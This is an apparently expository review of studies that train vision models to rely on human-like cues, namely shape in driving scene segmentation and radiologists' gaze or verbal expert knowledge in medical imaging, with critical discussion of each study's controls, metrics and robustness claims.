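Some researchers have tried to make road models rely on shape, as people do, without recording people. The cue-conflict images that revealed texture bias in classifiers each show a single object, so they don't suit models that segment whole street scenes. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) therefore make two versions of each street scene. One smooths away texture by spreading colours along edges but not across them. The other divides the image into irregular cells and fills each with a randomly chosen piece of the same image, which keeps the textures but destroys most shapes.

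A model's shape bias then depends on its mIoU on the two versions, each divided by the average for all models:

shape bias = relative shape score ÷ (relative shape score + relative texture score)

Suppose models average 20% on the shape version and 30% on the texture version. A model that scores 30% on both has a relative shape score of 1.5 and a relative texture score of 1, so its shape bias is 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. A value above 0.5 means the model uses shape relative to texture more than the average model does.

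The researchers tested 23 segmentation models on Cityscapes. They also measured how much of its ordinary mIoU each model kept after changes to the images such as lower contrast, blur and added noise. Models with a stronger shape bias tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Type | Ordinary mIoU | Shape bias | mIoU kept on altered images |
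|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Convolutional | 77.9% | 0.37 | 40% |
| DeepLabV3+ | Convolutional | 80.2% | 0.42 | 43% |
| FCN | Convolutional | 75.2% | 0.43 | 42% |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 80.8% | 0.48 | 41% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | Transformer | 83.5% | 0.57 | 57% |
| SegFormer | Transformer | 81.9% | 0.58 | 56% |
| SETR | Transformer | 76.2% | 0.65 | 53% |

Transformers had more shape bias and were more robust than convolutional networks, but within each type, more shape bias did not go with more robustness. The convolutional networks kept about the same share of their accuracy whatever their shape bias, and of the three transformers, the one with the most shape bias was the least robust. The overall correlation may therefore come from other differences between the two types, such as their design or training. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise found no general link between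 shape bias and robustness among classifiers of a single design.

Making a model rely more on shape is a stronger test than comparing existing models. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, 2026) does this for near-infrared cameras, which give steady contrast by day and night. Few labelled near-infrared images exist, so the team trained models on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones from Seoul. Near-infrared light changes how surfaces look but preserves edges, so shape is probably the more reliable cue.

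The method has two steps. First, an image generator adapted with a few dozen real near-infrared pictures gives the artificial scenes a near-infrared look. Software then divides each scene into irregular cells and repaints some of them in the styles of different paintings, so that texture no longer predicts the labels well. The method reduced the gap in model accuracy between artificial and real images by up to 63.6% for street scenes and 28.4% for car interiors.

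Unlike the CARLA experiments, this test used real images. But the new conditions were not completely unfamiliar, because the first step used pictures from the same kind of camera. The headline figures also don't show how much of the gain came from making texture unreliable and how much from imitating the camera. As with Stylized-ImageNet, the added variety could explain part of the gain.

None of these driving studies tested a model aligned with human similarity judgements, such as AligNet. A suitable experiment would put the AligNet and UnAligNet versions of one model into the same segmentation system, train both on clear-weather street images and test them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. AligNet helped least with corruptions and changes of style, so a large benefit in bad weather would be surprising.

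## Trials of expert gaze and expert knowledge in medical imaging models

Radiologists reading a chest X-ray look mostly at the lungs and heart, and little at the edges, where technicians often put metal markers. A model trained to attend to the same places might stop using the markers to guess the hospital. But this can solve only part of the problem, because Zech and colleagues found signs of which hospital an X-ray came from in most regions of the image, almost certainly including those that radiologists study.

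### How gaze becomes a training signal

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from an eye tracker that takes 1,200 measurements a second and also records pupil width. Software identifies the fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and turns them into a map of how much attention each part of the picture received.

Developers have used gaze in three main ways. One is masking, which blacks out whatever the expert did not look at. In GazeRIB, each fixation keeps a circle of the picture visible, brightest at the centre and fading to black at a radius r:

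r = 50 + (duration × pupil width) ÷ 10

A fixation lasting 200 milliseconds with a pupil 4 millimetres wide gives a radius of 50 + 80 = 130 pixels. If the tracker recorded the fixation perfectly, a point 65 pixels from its centre keeps half its brightness, before some final smoothing. A point more than 130 pixels away goes black unless another fixation covers it.

Another method leaves the image intact and adds a loss on the model's attention map, as GABRIL does for driving. This discourages the model from using a marker but doesn't prevent it, whereas a mask removes the marker from the training image. The mask also removes any disease the expert didn't look at.

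The third way matches image regions to report text. It needs recordings of radiologists dictating their findings as they read, so that software can identify where they were looking during each sentence. Training then makes the model's vector for the sentence more similar to its vectors for those regions.

### Two earlier gaze-guided models

In *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried to stop a model from relying on shortcuts in the background, such as the empty area around the breast in a mammogram. Their vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches and masks all but the 49 that radiologists looked at most. A bypass returns the original patches to the last layer so the model keeps the overall layout.

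The mask raised accuracy from 83.1% to 92.8% on mammograms, and from 81.2% to 85.6% on chest X-rays that might show a collapsed lung. Masks that Ma and colleagues based on a network's own activity left accuracy on the mammograms at 83.1% and raised it on the X-rays to 82.4% at best, so the radiologists' gaze seems to have added something. In the AEGIS driving experiment, by contrast, maps of a network's own activity gave most of the benefit of human gaze.

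The X-ray result is weaker than it looks. Always answering "no collapsed lung" would be right for 77% of the collection, and gaze did not improve the area under the curve (74.5% without it and 74.1% with it). The model may have changed how readily it reported a collapsed lung without getting better at telling the two kinds of X-ray apart.

The team compared maps of what influenced the two models and judged by eye that gaze had improved the maps for 264 of 410 mammograms. The 410 included training images. The team presented this as evidence that gaze had corrected shortcuts, but such maps are weaker evidence than the edited images that DeGrave and colleagues used to test COVID-19 detectors.

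A mask used only in training can't stop a model from relying on a shortcut in a new picture. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, therefore trained one part of their model to predict a gaze map for any picture. The other part is a graph network, which links each patch to the patches nearest to it and combines their information. The distance from patch i to patch j is:

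distance = feature difference + 3 × (gazeᵢ − gazeⱼ)² × gazeᵢ

Suppose patch i has a gaze value of 0.9. The second term adds 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.03 to its distance from a patch with a value of 0.8, but 3 × 0.64 × 0.9 ≈ 1.73 to its distance from one with a value of 0.1. Patches that radiologists would study therefore tend to link to each other rather than to the background. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.2% on the collapsed-lung X-rays, and from 75.7% to 85.1% on a collection covering pneumonia and heart failure.

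Neither team reported a test at another hospital. Ma and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so a model that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from could still have done well. Wu and colleagues mention hospital-specific marks as a reason for their work, but their evidence that the model avoids shortcuts is again a set of attention maps.

Both teams also tried an existing attention loss on ordinary ResNets. It raised or lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on the collapsed-lung X-rays, and raised it by about five points on the collection covering pneumonia and heart failure. But a ResNet-18 without gaze scored 71.7% on the collapsed-lung collection in one paper and 83.2% in the other. That difference is larger than any gain from gaze on this collection, so the details of training and testing clearly matter a lot.

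### GazeRIB at Emory and on outside data

GazeRIB included outside data. Five radiologists and three residents (doctors still training in radiology) read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each over about three months. Their gaze recordings produced 5,685 masked images, which Kittisut and colleagues used to train models to grade lung disease as normal, mild, moderate or severe. They then tested the models on 2,897 other X-rays from the same health system, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

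The team first trained the whole network on the masked images. They then froze everything except the final classifier and trained a new classifier on the 80 original images, so the finished model works on ordinary X-rays without an eye tracker. They repeated this for seven network designs, with ten runs for each source of gaze.

The main score was macro F1. For each grade, precision is the share of the model's answers of that grade that are correct, and recall is the share of X-rays of that grade that the model finds. F1 combines them:

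F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the four grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. About 35% of the Emory X-rays were severe. A model that always predicted "severe" would have a precision of 35% and a recall of 100% for that grade, which gives an F1 of 52%. Its F1 would be zero for the other three grades, making its macro F1 13%.

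For the outside data, the team reduced the four grades to normal or abnormal and measured ROC-AUC, the same metric as the AUC in the pneumonia tests, given here as a percentage (50% is chance). The outside data came from two collections: SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, with 6,054 studies from Spain's Valencia region and an international database, and MIMIC-Eye, which supplied 1,938 images. The table gives the score without gaze, then the change in percentage points for each source of gaze.

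| Gaze used in training | Macro F1, Emory | ROC-AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | ROC-AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 68.8% | 67.4% |
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists and one resident | +5.33 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

At Emory, every panel improved macro F1 significantly, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but no single reader did. All four panels also helped on SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA. On MIMIC-Eye, no panel differed significantly from the models without gaze, and the average single reader made them worse (p = 0.008).

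The averages combine very different results. On SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, training with gaze from all eight readers raised ResNet-18's score from 74.6% to 81.9% but lowered that of Swin, a type of vision transformer, from 76.8% to 70.6%. Only two of the seven networks trained with this gaze scored higher than Swin trained without gaze. For someone choosing a model for a new hospital, the choice of network would have mattered about as much as the use of gaze.

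Pooled gaze also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. When models classified X-rays at Emory as normal or abnormal, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.142 to between 0.069 and 0.080. But a small gap doesn't make a model useful for diagnosis, because a model that gave every X-ray a probability of being abnormal equal to the share of abnormal ones would have a gap of zero without distinguishing between any of them.

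### Did the gaze cause the gains?

GazeRIB's gains are hard to credit to gaze because the models with and without gaze were trained differently. Kittisut and colleagues retrained the whole network for the gaze models, but for the models without gaze they froze a network trained on ImageNet and trained only the final classifier. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of gaze from that of the extra learning. They kept the network frozen because retraining it on 80 pictures risks overfitting, which is a reasonable concern, but a network retrained on unmasked pictures would have shown how much the masks added.

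They also did not test random or centre-weighted masks. A centre-weighted mask is an obvious control because radiologists' gaze follows a similar pattern from one X-ray to the next. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, divided 41 chest X-rays into 16 squares each and found that five radiologists consistently looked longest at the four central squares. A fixed mask over the lungs and heart might therefore produce much of the effect of using gaze data. The neural harmonizer experiments also lacked this kind of control.

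Another possible explanation is that pooling readers shows the network more of each X-ray, in more versions. A mask from one unassisted reading keeps about 21% of the picture, while the masks of all eight readers together cover 45%. Random masks would test this explanation, because they could also show the network more of each X-ray but would involve no expertise. The number of masked pictures can't be the whole explanation, because the five radiologists supplied 68% more of them than the three residents and helped slightly less. But this comparison doesn't show whether the masks had to come from experts.

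The p-values also don't reflect how small the sample is. Seven designs with ten runs each give 70 comparisons for each source of gaze, but all of them use the same 80 X-rays. The tests show that the gains were consistent across training runs, but they can't show that the gains would hold for another 80 X-rays or another three residents, since the team tried only one panel of each kind. Nearly half of the masks also came from readings with an AI system's output beside the X-ray, which may have influenced where the experts looked.

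Choosing the best reader by results at one hospital would also have been a mistake. The radiologist whose gaze helped most at Emory (+3.81 points of macro F1) ranked last of the eight on both outside collections, with losses of 1.55 and 2.37 points of ROC-AUC.

### Matching gaze to reports

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning*, trained a CLIP-type model called EGMA on 3,689 images, with gaze linked to dictated sentences. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled images in a collapsed-lung collection, EGMA had an AUC of 90.8%, against 88.8% for the best of the other medical models. With all the labels, the scores were 93.3% and 92.5%. Because the models were fine-tuned on labels from the collection they were tested on, these results measure how easily they adapt to new data, not how well they perform on it without adaptation.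 EGMA also differed from the other models in ways besides its use of gaze.

Lee and colleagues introduce GazeX, a model that writes reports and answers questions about chest X-rays. It builds on Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, and learned from recordings of five radiologists. For each finding a radiologist mentioned, software collected the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds and grouped them into clusters. GazeX learned to predict where these clusters were, to follow them in order and to restore their order after the software shuffled them.

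Most tests of Lee and colleagues' model don't measure robustness, because the questions it answered and the phrases it had to locate came from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied the X-rays for its gaze training. The exception is a test on IU X-ray, a collection from Indiana University. A version fine-tuned only on MIMIC-CXR wrote reports for these X-rays without further training, and Lee and colleagues report that it scored highest for clinical accuracy among the models they compared.

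This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that gaze was responsible. Performance fell when the team removed the parts of the training that used gaze, but they ran this comparison on MIMIC-CXR data. Running it on IU X-ray would show whether gaze helps on another institution's images.

### Passing on expert knowledge in words

Experts can also explain in words what matters for a diagnosis, which takes far less time than marking or reading hundreds of images. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) used a large vision-language model to turn such descriptions into corrections for a small medical classifier.

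The method first computes which pixels influenced the classifier's answer and groups them into clusters. The vision-language model receives the image, the clusters and a short description of the class, and judges whether each cluster covers something relevant. Fine-tuning then discourages the classifier from using the irrelevant ones:

total loss = classification loss + λ × squared sensitivity to pixels in irrelevant clusters

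To limit the work involved, the team applied this only to the training images on which the classifier was most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident answers. Among knee X-rays, 56% of those chosen this way contained the shortcut, compared with 25% of those chosen at random.

That shortcut was a hospital tag, "L" or "R", which the researchers had added to 50% of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. If the two classes are equally common, a knee with a tag is healthy 95% of the time. The test images had equal numbers of healthy and arthritic knees both with and without tags, so the tag no longer predicted whether a knee was arthritic.

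The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst out of the four. For example, a classifier that scores 95%, 94% and 93% on three groups and 60% on arthritic knees with tags would average 85.5%, even though it misdiagnoses 40% of the knees in that last group. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the vision-language model and by 20 with the newer GPT-5, though results varied too much between runs to be sure that GPT-5 was better. The method also raised worst-group accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages were the shortcut.

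Rebalancing the training images so that all four groups were equally common raised worst-group accuracy even more on the knee images. But it lowered overall accuracy and requires someone to record which images contain a tag, two problems that Koebler and colleagues avoided.

The expert knowledge involved was quite basic. On the knees, the vision-language model was only meant to recognise that a tag isn't part of a knee, not to judge which part of the joint mattered. This works because the tag is in its own corner of the image. No cluster can isolate a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as sharpness in an X-ray or staining in a tissue slide. Masks and attention losses have the same weakness.

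Similarity judgements might work better against these shortcuts. A pathologist could compare two slides of the same cancer from different laboratories with a slide of healthy tissue from one of those laboratories, and pick the healthy slide as the odd one out. A model trained on many such answers would have to ignore differences in staining. None of these medical trials tested a model aligned with similarity judgements. AligNet's judgements come from people comparing everyday objects, so they contain little information about tumours.

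### What experts miss

Gaze supervision assumes that experts look at everything that matters. Lee and colleagues describe an X-ray on which only one of the radiologists reported a shadow behind the heart. GazeX highlighted the same area. However, the team counted errors against the radiologists' majority vote, so a finding that only one of them reported counts as a false alarm, even if it is real.

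The same problem affects signals that no expert uses. In GazeRIB, the Emory labels came from readers' scores, the SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA labels from a panel of 22 radiologists, and the MIMIC-Eye labels from radiologists' reports. A model that detected disease too faint for people to see would be marked wrong on all three datasets. Only labels from another source, such as a laboratory test or a later scan, could show whether training on gaze makes a model ignore useful signals that experts don't use.

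Kittisut and colleagues cite eye-tracking research from 1978 which found that radiologists missed lung nodules both because they never looked at them and because they looked without recognising them. Masking keeps a nodule visible if the radiologist looked at it, even without recognising it, so the network can still learn from it. If the radiologist never looked at it, the mask blacks it out, and the network has to learn the label from an image that no longer shows the evidence. Pooling several readers makes this less likely, because at least one of them has probably looked in the right place, which may partly explain why GazeRIB's panels did better than its individual readers.
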